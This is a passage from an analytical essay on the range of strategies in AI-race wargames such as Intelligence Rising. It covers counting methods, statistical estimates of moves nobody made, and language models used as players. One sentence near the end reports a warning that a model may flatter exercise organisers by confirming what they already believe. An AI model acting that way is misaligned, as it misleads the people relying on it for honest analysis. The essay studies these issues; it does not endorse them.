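These figures depend on what counts as a type. A government takeover of a company does not clearly fit any type on the list, and adding it as a twelfth would double the count to about 19 million. Splitting regulation into licensing, export controls and so on would raise it further.

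The count also greatly overstates the number of meaningfully different strategies, because many combinations have the same effect. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples of how teams gather resources, Alphabet opens research centers in Europe and Africa, the US government gives AI researchers more visas, and Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its video games. In the game, all of these increase research capacity.

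Suppose only three of the eleven types affect who reaches the most advanced AI first. For that question, the 28 of the 55 pairs that include none of the three are interchangeable. The other 27 pairs reduce to six distinct cases, depending on which of the three they include. Each team then has seven distinct choices, and the four teams have 7^4, or 2,401, combinations.

Someone has to decide which three types matter, and that depends on the question being asked. A tax on technology companies might greatly affect unemployment without changing who wins the race. In an exercise, the facilitator decides much of this. If they rule that public campaigns never change anything, for example, all public campaigns become interchangeable.

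If each of the 43 Intelligence Rising games lasted four turns, the facilitators saw at most 172 combinations, about 0.002% of the nine million and 7% of the 2,401. If players found most of the important moves, they did so by searching in sensible places rather than by trying everything.

### Why the same moves keep coming back

The facilitators sorted what they remembered into twelve clusters, which contain 25 more specific trends. Some clusters are about moves, such as espionage, and others are about results, such as several teams reaching radically transformative AI on the same turn. The number of clusters is not a count of what players tried, because the study covered recurring strategies and storylines. Even a brilliant move would not have qualified if one player made it only once.

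Still, players who could do almost anything kept doing similar things, perhaps because only a few moves matter. AI progress depends on researchers, data and computing power, so a team that is behind can try to get more of them, steal the leader's results, negotiate or attack. Any sensible player would discover these options. Actors without an AI lab seldom changed a result, which fits this explanation. Chip restrictions and failed pauses also came up in the Warsaw exercise, which fits too, though its starting scenario centered on the same US-China rivalry.

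The other possibility is that the same moves recur because the players and facilitators are similar. The three facilitators are close in age, share a gender and have similar academic affiliations. They describe their players as mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Players' backgrounds did affect what they tried: those with technical training concentrated on AI capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets.

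Players also often objected to a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to determine what happens to everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this objection may be a blind spot, since the East India Company had enormous power in the 1700s.

Assigning roles can partly offset this similarity. Avin and colleagues cite work by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. But a player who has never worked in government can take on a president's aims without gaining a president's knowledge of what governments can do.

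The best evidence that players missed possible moves is that the government players struggled to invent policies. Most of their actions pursued national advantage or responded to harms from AI products already in use. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or getting close to radically transformative AI. The facilitators complained about a lack of ideas, which they would have had little reason to do if only a few policies mattered and these players had found them.

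The change of format may also have narrowed play. In the early free-form games, players chose their own roles, and the topics that came up included religion, new social movements, social robots and the environment. None of these has its own cluster in the later study, where players usually represented two governments and two companies. Religion might not have changed who won the race, but players in those roles were unlikely to test whether it could.

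A much older case shows how much the players and the game's design can affect the result. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions created the first political-military simulations to study how nuclear weapons affect war and international politics. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games, while the social scientists held back. The article attributes this mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. Someone who had seen only the mathematicians' games might have concluded that nuclear crises almost always end in nuclear war.

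Both explanations are probably right, but about different moves. Theft and fights over chips are direct ways to gain what AI progress depends on or deny it to rivals, so they would likely recur with other players. The thin government policy seems much more likely to reflect the limits of these particular players.

A researcher could test this by comparing groups that have little in common. Suppose some AI researchers and some diplomats play the same exercise separately, and each group comes up with 20 types of move. If 16 types appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20/16, or 25. If only 4 do, the estimate is 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if the groups think alike, because their lists will overlap even if both have missed many moves.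 Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to design and run such games so that people can compare what they learn.

### Estimating the moves that nobody has made

Statisticians can also estimate what is missing from a single set of records. Suppose a list of 200 moves includes 30 types of move that players made exactly once and 10 that they made exactly twice.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next move will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of moves. Here that is 30/200, or 15%. The reasoning is that a move picked at random from the 200 has a 15% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing, a wartime codebreaking colleague.

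The Chao1 method, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates the minimum number of types that players could have used but didn't. The formula is

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

which here gives 900/20, or 45. Suppose that all the rare types are equally rare, and that each has an expected count of λ in 200 moves. The standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) implies that the number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once, and that the number seen once is λ times the number never seen. Since 10 is one third of 30, λ is two thirds, and 30 divided by two thirds is 45. If some types are much rarer than others, more than 45 are missing, which is why the estimate is a minimum.

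Together, the estimates imply that each move has a 15% chance of being one of the 45 unseen types, or about 1 in 300 for each type. Four teams taking two policy actions a turn make 32 moves in a four-turn game, so the next game should reveal four or five new types. Finding half of the 45 would take about 200 more moves.

The answers are very sensitive to how the researcher sorts the moves, as these further invented figures show.

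| How the researcher sorts the same 200 moves | Types seen once | Types seen twice | Chance that the next move is new | Minimum number of unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under broad headings | 5 | 5 | 2.5% | 2 or 3 |
| As in the example | 30 | 10 | 15% | 45 |
| With fine distinctions | 80 | 20 | 40% | 160 |

Both methods also assume that moves are independent random draws with fixed probabilities. Moves in an exercise are not independent, since one cyberattack often provokes another. Counting the games in which each type of move appears, instead of counting moves, would reduce this problem. The probabilities also change over the years as players learn more about AI and designers revise the rules. If the facilitator asks for occasional long shots, players will also make more one-time moves than they otherwise would.

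Even with perfect records, these methods estimate only the moves that this kind of player would eventually make. If nobody in the group would ever think of a certain treaty, it has no chance of appearing in any game and isn't counted among the 45. The methods therefore don't get around Schelling's theorem.

The forms that Intelligence Rising's facilitators filled in can't support either method. The rankings of eleven preset themes (different from the eleven action types) don't show how often anything happened, so nobody can tell which moves happened once or twice. The themes are also the same on every form, so a completely new kind of attack would have to go under an existing theme, such as military action or espionage. A new move could appear in a facilitator's own description of a game's main events, but only if they thought it important, and most games have no form at all.

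Better records might already exist, because the online games ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and some of the in-person games used the same digital materials. If anyone kept the teams' written actions, two researchers could sort them separately and compare their results. Future games could save every action, including failed ones.

### What an invented move proves

A player's new move proves that someone could think of it, which refutes any claim that nobody would and shows that a model without the move is incomplete. It doesn't prove that the move is feasible, since the facilitator may have been wrong to let it work. For example, one player tried to recruit engineers through Tencent's video games. Tencent could probably do this, but the evidence for that is the popularity of its games.

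A new move in an exercise does not show what real leaders are likely to do. Players used nuclear weapons in a few Intelligence Rising games, for instance, but they faced no real consequences.

The absence of a move proves even less. If players make a move in 1% of games, there is a 65% chance that it won't appear in any of 43 games. If they make it in 5% of games, the chance of missing it is still 11%.

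Researchers can also compare an exercise with what happened later. Within four years, real people had done several important things that the game run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no good way to represent. The researchers write that they didn't specifically anticipate the release of ChatGPT and the explosion of interest that followed. They also mention Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI and his attempt to raise trillions of dollars as the kind of development that is difficult to model. Small startups built many of the best AI products in those years, but the game's companies were technology giants, and facilitators brought in startups only as outside shocks.

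### Can language models widen the search?

Human exercises are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that earlier attempts to automate wargames had largely ignored those in which players can propose any move, and shows that language models make it possible to automate them. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames in *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025). They argue that AI systems are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it.

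Models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, while people can play dozens over several months (League and Dawson, 2026, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). The software can also save every move, which would solve the problem with the facilitators' forms.

Running more games doesn't necessarily reveal more strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple AI race in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development is faster, but it raises the chance that the winner ends up with nothing. The researchers used a clustering program to group similar patterns of play in the first five rounds of 340 human records and 420 records from seven language models.

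The program found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the humans. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, as did 93% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of records fell into three patterns. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records, however, fit no pattern. The players had only two moves and could not invent others, but five rounds still allow 32 sequences of choices, and most of the models varied their sequences much less than people did.

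The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human records came from hundreds of different people, whereas each model's 60 records are more like one person playing 60 times. Several models together would cover more of the strategy space, since the Gemini models in the study mostly played aggressively while the Claude models usually began cautiously.

Instructions can also make one model's play more varied. In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues told some models to play executives with particular attitudes to risk. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time as a cautious executive and 63% as a bold one, though the researchers had to supply these attitudes. However, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models couldn't represent meaningful variation among opponents in a US-China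 crisis.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times won't reveal them. This would also mislead someone using the Good–Turing method. Suppose a model uses only 20 types of move, all equally often. After 1,000 moves, each type will have come up about 50 times and none just once, so the estimated chance of a new type is zero. That estimate would be correct for the model, but it doesn't help predict what a person or a different model might try next.

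Models may also repeat history when they should be inventing. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. League and Dawson suggest testing when this occurs by starting from the true historical situation and changing it a little more each time. They expect a model with detailed information about the game to be more likely to try something new.

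Matlin and colleagues warn of related failures of imagination. Biases from training can give a model blind spots about what an adversary might do, and models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. A model may also flatter the people running the exercise by confirming what they already believe. The risks grow when AI systems both propose the moves and decide their outcomes. If the same model does both, whatever keeps it from proposing a good idea might also lead it to reject that idea when someone else proposes it.

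A new move is also of little use if it doesn't suit the opponents. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a limited force among several battlefields and wins each one where they send more than the opponent. Human participants did better than language models, even when there were equal numbers of human and model strategies. The models' strategies were usually legal and plausible but poorly matched to what the other players were doing.

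The design of an exercise can affect a model's play as much as it affects a person's. League and Dawson gave AI players a crisis between two nuclear powers and let them choose their own goals and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, but in those games the players chose their moves from a menu.

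League and Dawson can't tell whether the menu made the difference, because their games also differed from Payne's in how players got their goals, and they ran each case only a few times. So it's still unclear whether models find peaceful options more often when they can write their own. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the menu and how players get their goals separately.

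People also disagree about what games between models can teach. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, treat wargames as a way to study human thinking, and argue that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but expect governments to rely increasingly on advice from AI. A model could then suggest a strategy that no official would have thought of, so the moves that models tend to propose would be part of the real strategy space, whether or not they resemble human ones.

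For now, models are probably most useful alongside human players. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) reports a comparison, made with wargaming experts, of wargame texts written by people and by a model. The model's texts were at least as good wherever a comparison was possible. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wider access to these tools would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. That could expand the search for strategies even if the models were unimaginative, because people who have never taken part in a wargame could run their own.

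Models could also help test whether human groups are missing moves. Before an exercise, several models could each propose a hundred moves, which the organizers would keep from the players. Afterwards, experts could compare the lists with what the players did and judge which of the unused ideas were feasible. They would need to check the ideas against published accounts of earlier exercises, because a model may have been trained on those accounts and be repeating a move that a person invented.
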